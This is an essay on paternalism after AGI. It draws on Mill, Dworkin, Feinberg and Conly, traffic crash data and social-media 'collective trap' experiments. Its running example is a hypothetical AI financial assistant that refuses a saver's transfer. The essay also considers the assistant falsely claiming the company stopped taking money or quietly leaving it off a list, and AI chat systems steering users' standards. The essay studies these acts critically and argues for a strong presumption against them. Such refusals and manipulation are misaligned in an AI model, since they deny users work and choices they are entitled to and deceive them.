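# Paternalism in a post-AGI world: when to override people's choices for their own good, and how to tell protection from control

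## What paternalism is and what advanced AI changes

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, to make them better off or protect them from harm. States practise it when they make motorcyclists wear helmets or workers pay into a pension. Doctors practise it when they keep a grim diagnosis from a patient, and a husband does when he hides sleeping pills from his depressed wife. Since at least the mid-nineteenth century, philosophers have argued about when such acts are right. AI systems are a new kind of party that can interfere in this way.

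Suppose an adult who manages her money through an AI financial assistant tells it to move most of her savings into a young company she believes in. The assistant examines the company's accounts, estimates that she will probably lose the money, and refuses to make the transfer. Whether the refusal was right depends largely on whether she understood the odds, whether anyone else lives off the savings, whether a warning would have been enough, and whether the assistant's maker earns more when the money stays where it is. This scenario is close to present practice. Customers of major US banks have given personal AI agents (software that acts on their behalf) access to their accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (October 2026). PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that the banks responded by letting outside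 agents see accounts but not move money on their own.

### Three conditions for a paternalistic act

Gerald Dworkin gives the standard analysis of paternalism in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another when it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

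Interference is the hardest of these to define. Threats, lies and withholding information that a person has a right to are clear cases. A less clear case is a father who doesn't trust one child with money, and so leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so the father may not have interfered. The savings case depends on the details. If the saver can make the transfer herself in two minutes on her bank's website, the assistant resembles a friend who declines to help. If only the assistant can access the account, or if it falsely reports that the company has stopped taking money, it plainly interferes.

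An interference can lack a person's consent even if she never objects to it. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines the practice as restriction against a person's will, which might exclude an override that the person never notices. Dworkin's wording includes such an override, because someone who does not know about an interference has neither agreed nor objected to it. An assistant that quietly drops the transfer from its queue therefore acts without the saver's consent just as much as one that argues with her.

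People can also consent in advance. An earlier essay by Dworkin, also titled *Paternalism* and first published in 1971, recalls Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. If the saver had told the assistant in January to block any large transfer she ordered in a burst of enthusiasm, a refusal in June would carry out her own instruction. A clause deep in the terms of service is a much weaker form of consent. Dworkin compares consenting in general to a protective system with signing a blank cheque, and says that such consent needs carefully defined limits.

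An assistant that misreads the accounts and blocks a sound investment still acts paternalistically, because the belief behind the motive need not be true. If software has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, the reasons that count are presumably those of the people who set its rules. The banks' restrictions on AI agents fail the motive condition, since International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026) lists security risks and liability for payments among the banks' concerns. Mixed motives are common. A legislature may pass a helmet law purely to protect riders, but the Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld one on the ground that injured riders might end up living at public expense. Dworkin concedes that requiring a restriction to be "only" for the person's own good may be too strict. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* (Pope, 2004) instead requires it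 to be *primarily* for the person's own good, which would include a refusal made mostly for the saver's sake and partly for the company's. That version probably suits commercial AI better, because few companies write safety rules without considering lawsuits.

An act that meets all three conditions may still be right. Dworkin prefers a definition that leaves this question open, so that two people can agree that the refusal is paternalistic but disagree about whether it was justified. The definition is not entirely neutral, because anyone who holds that the assistant withheld information the saver had a *right* to has already made a moral judgement.

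### Kinds of paternalism

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge, with no time for a warning. Mill argued that a bystander may seize him and turn him back without any real infringement of his liberty, since "he does not desire to fall into the river". A soft paternalist would let the bystander hold him only until it is clear whether he knows the bridge is unsafe. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the bystander must let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway.

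Mill added that when harm is possible but not certain, only the person himself can judge whether the risk is worth running. Others should warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. A risky investment might lose money but isn't certain to, so on Mill's terms the assistant should warn the saver and then make the transfer, unless something has disturbed her judgement.

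Pope regards soft paternalism as morally uncontroversial and hard paternalism as very controversial, and warns that writers also call them "weak" and "strong". Dworkin uses those two words for a different distinction. A weak paternalist will interfere when people choose the wrong means to their ends, and a strong paternalist will also interfere when the ends themselves are mistaken. A weak paternalist may restrain someone who jumps from a window in the false belief that he will float to the ground. Someone who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous has made no factual mistake, so only a strong paternalist may restrain him. If the saver wants a secure retirement and mistakenly thinks the young company is a safe way to get it, the refusal serves her own end. But if she would rather back an invention she loves and retire poor, the refusal replaces her end with another.

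The soft–hard and weak–strong distinctions are independent. Suppose the saver has read and understood the failure rates but still trusts her hunch about this one company. Blocking her would be hard paternalism, because she is choosing knowingly. It would also be weak paternalism, because she wants a secure retirement and may well be mistaken about how to get one.

Paternalism is pure when a rule restricts only the people it protects, as when a town closes a beach to swimmers because no lifeguard is on duty. It is impure when the rule also restricts other people, as when a ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers to protect smokers. Refusing the saver's transfer is pure paternalism, while a law against taking small savers' money for new companies would be impure, because it would restrict the founders. Dworkin distinguishes such laws from laws that prevent harm to others, like those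 against pollution, because smokers can avoid the harm by not smoking, while people who breathe a factory's fumes can't avoid it. Impure paternalism may need stronger reasons than pure paternalism, because some people lose liberty for the good of others.

Most paternalism is concerned with a person's welfare, chiefly their physical and psychological condition, but moral paternalism is concerned with their character. For example, some people would forbid prostitution even where it is safe and pays a decent living, because they think selling sex corrupts the seller. If an assistant blocked the transfer to keep the saver out of poverty, that would be welfare paternalism. If it did so to keep her from becoming greedy, that would be moral paternalism. Blocking the transfer because speculation is wrong in itself, whatever its effect on her, would not be paternalism. Philosophers call the corresponding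 view about law legal moralism.

### What "post-AGI" means

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and definitions of it differ. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, 2026). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) requires only median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks, while one definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) requires a match for the best human professionals at virtually all of them. A post-AGI world is one in which AI systems match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. The term refers to a class of scenarios with no date attached, and *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) uses it the same way. When OpenAI released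 its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Researchers disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says it arrived with large language models, while the AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel says Astra only does faster what he could do himself. AI systems have solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, and *From AGI to ASI* reports that they have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The evidence from the labour market is more uneven. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) found that US firms more exposed to AI agents went on to post fewer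 new jobs, but the drop was mainly in non-senior positions, with no significant effect on senior ones.

### Three changes that AI brings

Designers of AI systems have begun to ask about paternalism in their own products. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that supports human flourishing, discusses when a system may constrain, redirect or resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. A family doctor might have asked the same questions, but AI differs from the doctor in what it can predict, in its influence on what people want, and in the cost and visibility of its actions.

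AI can make predictions about individuals. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers a user's motivations from their interactions, and lists paternalism among the risks. It adds that AI outputs often sound authoritative, which hides the subjective judgements in them. Better prediction weakens one traditional reason for leaving adults alone, namely that outsiders know too little about them. Predicting *regret* goes further than inferring motivations. Dworkin describes parental paternalism as a wager that the child will one day see the wisdom of the restriction. An assistant that overrides an adult's choice because it predicts regret makes the same wager. It is hard to settle, because the saver may eventually learn that the company failed, but not how she would have felt about having tried.

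AI systems also influence the preferences they serve. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that people often come to them without stable preferences, so the guidance helps to form the path they take. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) documents a pattern in real conversations in which the AI judges users' spending, dating and careers over anywhere from ten to more than two hundred exchanges, and users frequently adopt its standards as their own. Such an assistant could influence whether people later regret its intervention or welcome it. If it tells the saver every week how wise it was to wait, her eventual gratitude is poor evidence that the refusal was right.

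Advanced AI also makes the override itself cheap, personal and hard to notice. A state that wants riders to wear helmets needs a law and police to enforce it, and everyone can read the law. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that held, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years, and a company could afford to examine every customer's every payment. It could block one customer's transfer and allow her neighbour's identical one because its forecasts for them differed, and neither would have a common rule to appeal to. The assistant could also override a choice without refusing anything, by leaving the young company off a list of options or putting it last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an office where a painting of a pair of eyes above the coffee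 pot raised payments for coffee, although most of the workers questioned had either not noticed the painting or not connected it with paying. The painting was meant to collect money, not to protect anyone, but similar methods could steer a saver for her own good, and she could not contest an override she never noticed.

Evidence from today's systems is only a partial guide to a post-AGI world. For now, a person who dislikes a chatbot's advice can usually close the window and ask someone else. Genewein and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating from current technology or from human intelligence, because an operator can copy, pause or speed up a digital system, and its copies can share what they learn. Conversations between one chatbot and one user are weak evidence of what would happen if copies of a single system advised most of a country.

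Someone judging the saver's case, or a larger one like it, can order the questions so that an early answer may make the rest unnecessary. The first questions are whose harm is at stake and whether the choice is really her own. If it is, the next are what would be better for her and whether the expected gain is worth the loss of choice. Only then does it make sense to ask whether a warning or a day's delay would work as well as a refusal, who gave this decider the authority, and how anyone would find out if the protection were really a form of control. All of these questions assume that an adult's choice deserves the benefit of the doubt, and that assumption needs an argument.

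## Why adults' choices get the benefit of the doubt, and how far

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin notes that the burden of proof in a case of paternalism could fall on whoever interferes, because the person loses some liberty, or on whoever objects, because the aim is to do the person good. He adds that Mill put the burden on those who want to overrule an adult of sound mind, but for children put it on those who want to leave them to their own choices.

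The presumption in favour of an adult's choice might be absolute, so that nobody may ever override it for her own good, or it might give way in some cases. Dworkin dismisses a third view, that a benefit to her always justifies overriding her choice, because it ignores the difference between help she agrees to and help forced on her. The saver's case is a useful test if she is competent and has thought about the investment, and nobody else depends on the money.

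### The case against overriding

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that each person cares more about her own well-being than almost anyone else does, and knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false, and they may misapply even true ones to her. Mill concludes that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". He thinks majorities do better with rules against harming others, because they are judging their own interests. On personal conduct they often just enforce their tastes, as the Puritans did when they suppressed music, dancing and the theatre.

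James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian critic of Mill, objected that nobody had shown most adults to know their interests so well, and pursue them so steadily, that compulsion could never help them. Mill's premises also support less than he concludes. In a review of Conly's *Against Autonomy*, Dworkin points out that Mill never called people the best judges of their own interests. The saver knows better than her assistant how she would feel about a poor old age, but she may know much less about the accounts of young companies. Elsewhere, as Dworkin notes in a 1971 essay, Mill allowed "very large and conspicuous exceptions" to the maxim that people understand their own business best. The argument from knowledge therefore supports only a presumption in favor of adults' own choices.

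Mill also valued choosing for its effect on the chooser. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, calls this the "moral muscles" argument and breaks it into steps, roughly as follows:

1. The highest human good is the growth of faculties such as perception, judgement, feeling and moral preference.
2. These faculties, like muscles, improve only with use.
3. People use them by making choices, so they need the freedom to make even foolish ones.
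4. Interference with free choice therefore sets back a person's good.

Mill sometimes makes the stronger claim that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". On that view, choosing for oneself is part of a good life as well as a way of learning to live one.

Feinberg replies that Mill shows only that a person always loses something when a decision is forced on her, not that the loss always exceeds the harm prevented. A saver who loses one decision in a lifetime keeps nearly all of her practice at deciding. Conly (2017), in *Paternalism, coercion and the unimportance of (some) liberties*, denies that there is always a loss, because some options have no value. Dworkin answers in his review that Conly treats liberty as something to promote, when a person can also *honour* a value by refusing to act against it, even where acting against it would produce more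 of it. Someone who honours honesty won't tell a lie to make two other people honest. Dworkin compares the right to make bad decisions about one's own life with the right of badly informed citizens to vote.

Kantians object that paternalism uses a person as a means to her own good, when she is entitled to set her own ends. They also condemn lying and force, the usual tools of paternalism. Cholbi (2016) finds both concerns in Mill, who sometimes objects to the loss of liberty and sometimes to the wrongful means, such as compulsion and control. The difference matters if an assistant leaves the young company off the saver's list of options. She could still invest in it, so she may have lost little liberty, but the assistant has manipulated her.

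The contemporary philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong both develop the objection from respect. Shiffrin argues that a paternalist substitutes his own judgement or agency for another person's, in a matter that is properly hers to control, because he thinks his own is better. This can be wrong even if it doesn't restrict her liberty. Quong argues that a paternalist acts on a negative judgement of someone's ability to decide well, even with the relevant information. He treats her as though she could not manage her own life, which denies her standing as a free and equal adult. Quong considers this presumptively wrong, which leaves room for exceptions.

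One reply is that the negative judgement may be true. If the evidence shows that the saver misreads failure rates, it is hard to see what is wrong with believing that she does. Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, adds that nearly everyone reasons badly in similar ways, and that letting a friend drink antifreeze because he mistakes it for a sports drink does not show him respect. Defenders of the objection can answer that the wrong lies in acting on the belief. A woman may correctly believe that her colleague is about to vote against his own interests, but she still should not fill in his ballot for him. On this view, a person's autonomy gives others a reason to set aside certain facts when they decide how to treat her, even if those facts are relevant to her welfare.

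Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, made the most uncompromising case against paternalism. He compares a person to an independent country, which another country may not take over just because it would govern better. A person's domain includes her body, her privacy, her property and at least her major decisions about work, marriage, religion, children and the like. Her authority over this domain is all or nothing, so even a minor intrusion violates it. In the same way, one foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty, though less seriously than fighter jets over its capital would. A choice that directly and mainly affects the chooser falls within her domain, and Feinberg holds that others may not override it for her own good, even when they have objective evidence that it will harm her. His example is a hard-working bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor every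 evening and goes back to work fresh the next morning. His habit may sadden his colleagues, and he could be doing more for the economy, but neither reason would justify making him stop.

Feinberg reused much of this material in *Harm to Self*, the third volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. There he defended soft paternalism, which allows others to stop a choice that is not voluntary enough. Arneson argues against this position in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. He first points out that interferences with self-determination vary enormously in degree, from a seat-belt rule to a theocracy that dictates every important choice. He calls it "fanaticism" to refuse absolutely to interfere when a very slight interference would save someone from an enormous loss. He then objects to the comparison with countries. A country may base its economic policy on delusions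 without losing its right to independence, so if people were sovereign in the same way, others would have to respect their deluded choices too, which Feinberg did not accept. Feinberg answered that such choices are not really the person's own, but Arneson doubts this because some people are impetuous by character and proud of it.

### The case for overriding

Sarah Conly, an emerita philosophy professor at Bowdoin College, rejects the high value that all these arguments place on choice. In *Against Autonomy* she argues that people respect adults' choices because they assume adults are good at working out how to reach their goals. Research in psychology and behavioural economics shows that adults make predictable mistakes, and Conly thinks care and introspection don't eliminate them. Warnings and high prices reduced smoking somewhat, but about 20 percent of American adults still smoked when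 she wrote, and she thinks most of them wished they didn't. Society already accepts some protection from error, such as prescription requirements for medicines, because most patients can't properly evaluate a drug even after reading about it. Conly concludes that the state should forbid more choices that defeat people's own goals. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit restaurant portions and personal debt, and raise compulsory saving. She judges a restriction only by whether its benefits outweigh its burdens, including psychological ones.

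In Jacobin's *How Much Liberty Should We Limit?* (2026), an interview published in October, Sarah Conly compares liberty to toothpaste, saying it is valuable only for what it does. On this account, losing a liberty whose bad consequences outweigh its good ones is no loss. According to the magazine, she favours limits on eating meat and on spreading "dangerous falsehoods," among other restrictions. These limits may not be paternalistic, because Conly (2025), in *Sarah Conly's "The Limits of Liberty"*, describes her latest book as an argument for limiting liberties that do great harm to *others*.

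Dworkin's best reply to Conly is about people who value something else above their health. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions that would save their lives, and some cancer patients refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility. Conly wants to serve people's own goals, so she would have to count these goals too. But a general law can't easily distinguish people who hold them from people who have simply miscalculated. In medicine, every competent patient has an absolute right to refuse treatment, even though doctors know that some will choose badly. Dworkin doubts that anyone who judges only by consequences can justify that right.

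Conly's argument is part of a broader consequentialist case, which holds that an override is right if it does more good than harm. Stephen thought compulsion was bad when its aim was bad, when it would not achieve its aim, or when its drawbacks were too great. If none of these applies, a consequentialist has no objection. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, proposes a much stricter test. He requires strong evidence that the person faces significant harm, that the override will probably work, that it will prevent more harm than it causes, and that no less restrictive method would work. The person must also have either little at stake in the restricted activity or an irrational attachment to it.

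The case is weaker if people can't reliably tell in advance which overrides will be beneficial. A consequentialist might then prefer a rule that forbids all overrides. People also disagree about what a good life includes. The saver may well gain from the refusal if a good life consists of health, wealth and longevity, but if it also includes making one's own decisions, the refusal takes away part of the good it is meant to protect.

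Another argument for interference is that it can protect freedom itself. Mill held that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. He argued that we leave a person's voluntary acts alone out of respect for his liberty, and that this reason doesn't apply to an act that would end his liberty for good. He therefore denied that anyone can claim a right to be "free not to be free". In his 1971 essay, Dworkin extends the argument to drugs that destroy the capacity for reasoned choice and to other dangerous decisions that can't be undone.

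Feinberg objects that future options are one part of a person's good, like health or wealth, so protecting them against her will still violates her sovereignty. Mill's argument also applies to fewer cases than it may seem to. Dworkin notes in his review that a ban on large sugary drinks protects health. If only a person's greater liberty could justify paternalism, Conly would lose most of her examples. If the company failed, the saver would have fewer options but could still choose among them. Mill says that the needs of life constantly require people to accept limits on their freedom, so losing future options cannot be enough to void a choice.

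Dworkin's own defence of paternalism is contractualist, meaning that it rests on what people would agree to. People know that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or irrational, so it would be reasonable for them to agree in advance to some limits on their own choices, as a kind of "social insurance". Dworkin thinks they would accept restrictions that protect goods they need for almost any plan of life, such as health, and some protection against irreversible decisions and decisions made in great distress. He thinks they would agree to a waiting period before suicide but not to an absolute ban, and he imagines a board that would have to meet the person but could not refuse permission.

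In Dworkin's discussion of smoking, the case for intervening depends on the type of mistake. A smoker who doesn't know the risks needs information. One who wants to stop but lacks the willpower might welcome compulsion, because it would serve a goal he already has. The hard case is a smoker who knows the figures but discounts them because the illness is decades away. Dworkin would allow the state some power here if the danger is severe, but admits that it is difficult to specify in advance which cases qualify. He would not ban mountaineering, because a ban would take away an activity that may be central to a climber's sense of who he is, whereas requiring a seat belt barely inconveniences a driver.

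Nobody has actually made this agreement, which weakens the defence. Even if the saver would accept a restriction if she were fully rational, the real woman may sincerely reject it. Dworkin's argument is stronger as a test of whether a restriction is reasonable than as a substitute for her consent.

### If the decider really does know better

Feinberg (1971), in *Legal Paternalism*, compared the paternalistic state to a parent who says that "daddy knows best". Most opponents of paternalism have replied that the state usually doesn't know best. But suppose the saver's assistant predicts the results of her choices far more accurately than she can, and also correctly predicts how she would judge those results by her own values. Some philosophers doubt that any planner could know this much about a person's good, but supposing it helps us see which arguments against paternalism depend on the planner's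 ignorance.

Mill's argument from knowledge loses most of its force because the assistant's forecast is about this saver, not investors in general. His premise about motive still holds, since an adviser can know what is best for her without caring about it. Dworkin wanted strict limits on paternalistic laws because lawmakers have plenty of "ignorance, ill-will, and stupidity". Better prediction would remedy the ignorance and stupidity but not the ill will. The saver would also need more than the assistant's own word to confirm that it knows better.

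Choosing for oneself has value even when someone else knows what would be best. Mill imagined a person whom others guide along a good path and keep out of harm's way, and asked what his "comparative worth as a human being" would be. But if choosing is one ingredient of a good life among others, a decider that knows what is good for a person will already have taken it into account. It may find that overriding her choice would deprive her of a little practice in judgement but let her keep her home. On this view, choice has weight, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

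That weight probably grows with the number of overrides. Mill says people exercise their faculties in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves. A doctor knows better than a patient about a few matters and sees her a few times a year. An AI system that knew better about everything would have a reason to intervene in her work, her friendships and her diet as well as her savings. Each intervention might do more good than harm, yet together they could leave her almost nothing to decide. Anyone who accepts Mill's argument should therefore count the decisions a person has already lost as well as the one in dispute.

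The objection from respect changes in a different way. Part of the insult in ordinary paternalism is that one adult claims to be more competent than another. If an AI system predicts better than every human, its judgement that the saver is less competent is true, but it is equally true of her bank manager, so it hardly marks her as inferior to other adults. Quong's version therefore loses some of its force, although he could reply that the system still denies her the standing to run her own life. Shiffrin's version loses less, because it depends on whose decision it is. A grandmaster who moves a beginner's piece may find the best move, but the choice was the beginner's. The grandmaster could have offered advice instead, and an assistant that knows more than the saver can usually tell her what it knows. If she understands the warning and still wants to invest, the assistant can't justify a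 refusal by pointing to facts she lacks.

Feinberg's argument from sovereignty should be unaffected, because he never claimed that people choose well. It also rules out overriding a choice because the person is predicted to regret it. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking for the image, knowing that older people tend to regret having started. In Feinberg's view, the present self has authority over the future self, so even a perfect forecast of regret gives nobody else the right to decide.

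But superior knowledge threatens sovereignty indirectly. Feinberg treats a choice as less than fully voluntary if it depends on a factual mistake that matters to the decision. A system that knows vastly more than the saver will find such a mistake in almost every choice she makes, so it could block her constantly and call it soft paternalism. Arneson warns that a very high standard of voluntariness would make the soft paternalist's position trivial, because few real choices would meet it. Protecting her sovereignty requires a standard that ordinary people can meet, such as understanding the main risks, and that doesn't rise each time machines learn more.

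AGI would make most arguments for paternalism stronger. A consequentialist who opposed all overrides because nobody could identify the good ones would lose that reason if AI could identify them. A rational person might also accept more paternalism as "social insurance" if the overrides were better judged. Conly's argument gains too, but it loses a safeguard. She says it gives no group a claim to rule others, because everyone shares the same defects of reasoning. If an AI system lacked those defects, her argument from error alone would not explain why it should not rule. She could still appeal to democracy, but that would require a theory of authority, which is separate from the question of who knows best.

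### An absolute ban or a strong presumption

Respect, sovereignty and the value of choosing all give reasons to leave an adult alone even when someone else knows better. It is less clear whether they ever allow exceptions. The value of choosing clearly does, because Mill's argument gives no reason to think that losing one choice is always worse than the harm this prevents. Quong calls his own objection to paternalism presumptive, so it can be outweighed. Strict Kantians and Feinberg's *Harm to Self* allow no exception once a choice is voluntary.

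Feinberg later gave up the absolute version. Pope traces the change to the final volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1988), where Feinberg conceded that preventing harm to oneself is always a relevant reason for a law, though rarely, if ever, a strong enough one to override autonomy. He had earlier suggested keeping sovereignty absolute but limiting it to critical life decisions, which would exclude the choice to wear a seat belt. This avoids the fishing-boat problem, but somebody then has to decide whether a choice is important enough to protect, and that judgement looks much like the weighing Feinberg wanted to avoid.

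Arneson's objection to absolutism seems right when the interference is tiny and the loss is enormous. Suppose the saver knowingly and voluntarily requests a transfer, and the assistant knows that it will leave her destitute and that she would reconsider if it were delayed by an hour. An absolute ban on paternalism forbids even that delay. Few people would accept this, and anyone who does needs a better reason than the comparison with national territory.

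The right of competent patients to refuse treatment is the best evidence on the other side. One explanation of that right is that doctors make mistakes and can abuse their power, so a firm rule is safer than case-by-case judgement. That explanation wouldn't apply to an infallible, well-meaning doctor. Yet many people would probably still object if such a doctor forced a blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness who understood that she would die without it. If so, their objection rests on respect or sovereignty, and it is strong enough to outweigh saving her life. Other considerations might still outweigh it, and it may not protect every choice equally. The patient refuses blood because of her deepest convictions, while a driver who doesn't wear a seat belt is usually just avoiding a minor inconvenience.

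A strong presumption against overriding people's choices fits these cases better than an absolute ban. The presumption is strongest for choices central to a person's life and for people who have already lost many decisions to others. It is weakest when the override is brief and protects something of great importance. Dworkin would put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities, and adapts a maxim from criminal law: "better ten men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". A better-informed decider can meet part of that burden by showing what harm is coming and how likely it is. To justify refusing the saver's transfer, it would also have to show why the decision should not be hers.

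## Separating harm to oneself from harm to others

Many restrictions that people call paternalistic exist at least partly to protect someone else. A ban on smoking in restaurants, for example, protects the waiters as well as the smokers. The presumption in favour of an adult's choice is a much weaker objection to these rules, because Mill and Feinberg defended each person's authority over her own life, which doesn't include authority to harm others. A decider should therefore first find out who might be harmed. If the harm to the waiters is serious enough to justify the ban, it hardly matters whether the smokers chose freely or would be happier without cigarettes.

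### A sorting procedure

A decider can sort a proposed restriction by asking these questions in order:

1. Would the restriction be worth having even if the chooser's own welfare counted for nothing? If so, the case is one of *harm to others*. The decider needs evidence that the restriction prevents enough harm, but no theory of what is good for the chooser.
2. If not, does each person take part because others do, although most would prefer that nobody did? That is a *collective trap*, and a common rule may give people something they want but can't get alone.
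3. If neither holds, the case is one of *harm to oneself*. Only the chooser's own good could justify the restriction, so it is paternalism and has to overcome the presumption against it.

If every loss or disappointment counted as harm, almost any choice would harm somebody. A man whose wife divorces him may suffer more than a man with a broken arm, yet few people would forbid divorce to spare him. Many liberals therefore count only harms that violate someone's rights, such as the right to life or bodily safety. Whether a choice harms others then depends on what rights one thinks people have, so two careful people may classify the same case differently.

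Many real cases involve both kinds of harm. Suppose the saver from the earlier example has a twelve-year-old son, and a third of her savings would cover his upbringing. His interests give a reason to protect only that third, so blocking the whole transfer would be paternalism for the other two-thirds. A decider can leave the chooser's own welfare out of the calculation and see how much of the restriction is still justified. The decider can also imagine that the harm to others has disappeared, for instance because the boy has inherited money from his grandmother. If the decider would still refuse the transfer, protecting the boy was not the main reason for refusing it.

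### Human driving when automated cars are safer

A driver who falls asleep may kill herself, her passenger or a cyclist, so driving risks harm both to oneself and to others. Automated cars make this overlap more important because they offer the same journey at a lower risk. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports that its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers did over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 percent fewer causing any injury. They had 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86 percent fewer involving cyclists and 82 percent fewer involving motorcyclists.

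Waymo does this analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that the government requires, and it publishes the data. The comparison leaves out freeways, and the cars have not yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately. The human figures also include drunk and distracted drivers, so they probably overstate the danger from a careful, sober driver.

Drivers of cars and light trucks made up about 44 percent of the people killed in US motor vehicle crashes in 2024. *Vehicle Occupants Killed, by Vehicle Type and Person Type*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, lists 17,268 drivers and 5,414 passengers killed in these vehicles. *Fatality Facts 2024*, from the insurers' research institute IIHS, puts all motor vehicle crash deaths that year at 39,254. The drivers' share overstates the harm they did to themselves, since some of them died because another driver ran a red light. Passengers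 are an intermediate case. An adult who accepts a lift from a friend when she could have taken an automated taxi has accepted much of the risk, but a child in the back seat or a pedestrian has not.

The argument for restricting human driving therefore doesn't need paternalism. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that once automated cars are safer for third parties, driving by hand should be illegal. Crash data give some support to their comparison with drunkenness. NHTSA found that drivers with an alcohol level of 0.08, the usual legal limit in the US, were about 3.9 times as likely to crash as sober drivers. In Waymo's data, human drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as the automated cars. The two ratios cover different kinds of crash, so they are only roughly comparable.

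A defender of human driving can reply that the absolute risk is tiny. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would be in a crash with a serious injury about once every 480 years. People impose small, avoidable risks on each other all the time, as a jogger does on a crowded pavement. Driving for pleasure adds more risk than driving to work instead of taking an automated car, because the pleasure driver could have stayed at home and endangered nobody. Yet few people think a pleasure drive wrongs the pedestrians along the route.

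This reply works better against blaming an individual driver than against a rule for all drivers, because tiny risks add up to thousands of deaths a year. Safety standards also rise with technology. Michael Dorf (Verdict, 2016) points out that few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, but nobody would now let a carmaker leave them out on the grounds that drivers can signal by hand. The case for a ban is much weaker where automated rides are scarce or expensive, because a ban there would prevent journeys as well as reduce risk.

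A restriction justified by protecting others should also go no further than that protection requires. Project Syndicate's *Self-Driving Cars and AI Ethics* mentions lower speed limits for human drivers as an alternative to a ban. An article in The Conversation proposes banning human drivers from public roads but setting aside places where they could enjoy driving without endangering others. Extending the ban to a lone driver on an empty private track would protect only her, so it would need a paternalist justification.

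### Collective traps

A student who joins TikTok doesn't violate the rights of a classmate who stays off it. But each new member leaves the classmate a little more isolated, and she may eventually join too, even if she would prefer that the app didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested for this pattern in experiments with US college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

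The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. A computer set the actual offer at random, so a student who exaggerated her price could not raise the payment and might miss a deal she wanted. Next, students named their price assuming that the researchers had also offered money to all the other participants at their university. Finally, each student chose whether all the participants, including her, should deactivate. The others would receive the payments they required, and a student who wanted everyone to deactivate had to say how much money she would give up to make it happen.

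| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment users needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users needed if others had offers to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |
| Average amount non-users would pay for everyone to quit | $65 | $39 |

The average TikTok user would have had to be paid $55 to quit by herself, but would have paid $24 for everyone on campus to quit. These figures imply that she would be $79 worse off as the only one to quit than if nobody on campus used the app. An economist who looked only at the $55 would conclude that TikTok benefits her. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report that among users who wished the platforms away, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok said they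 stayed mainly for fear of missing out. Map apps, which the researchers tested for comparison, showed no such trap.

There is strong evidence that a trap exists, but weaker evidence of its size. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users the researchers approached agreed to take part. The mass shutdown never happened, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to join. The Instagram figure for non-users comes from just 25 people. Although 60 percent of TikTok users would have paid for a four-week break across campus, only 33 percent said they would rather live in a world without TikTok, so wanting a shared pause does not imply wanting abolition.

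Suppose the students at one college vote to stay off these apps during exams. The rule isn't paternalistic towards those who voted for it, because they consented to it and already wanted to stop if the others did too. It also doesn't assume that they reason badly. Bursztyn and colleagues show that perfectly rational people with full self-control can fall into such a trap.

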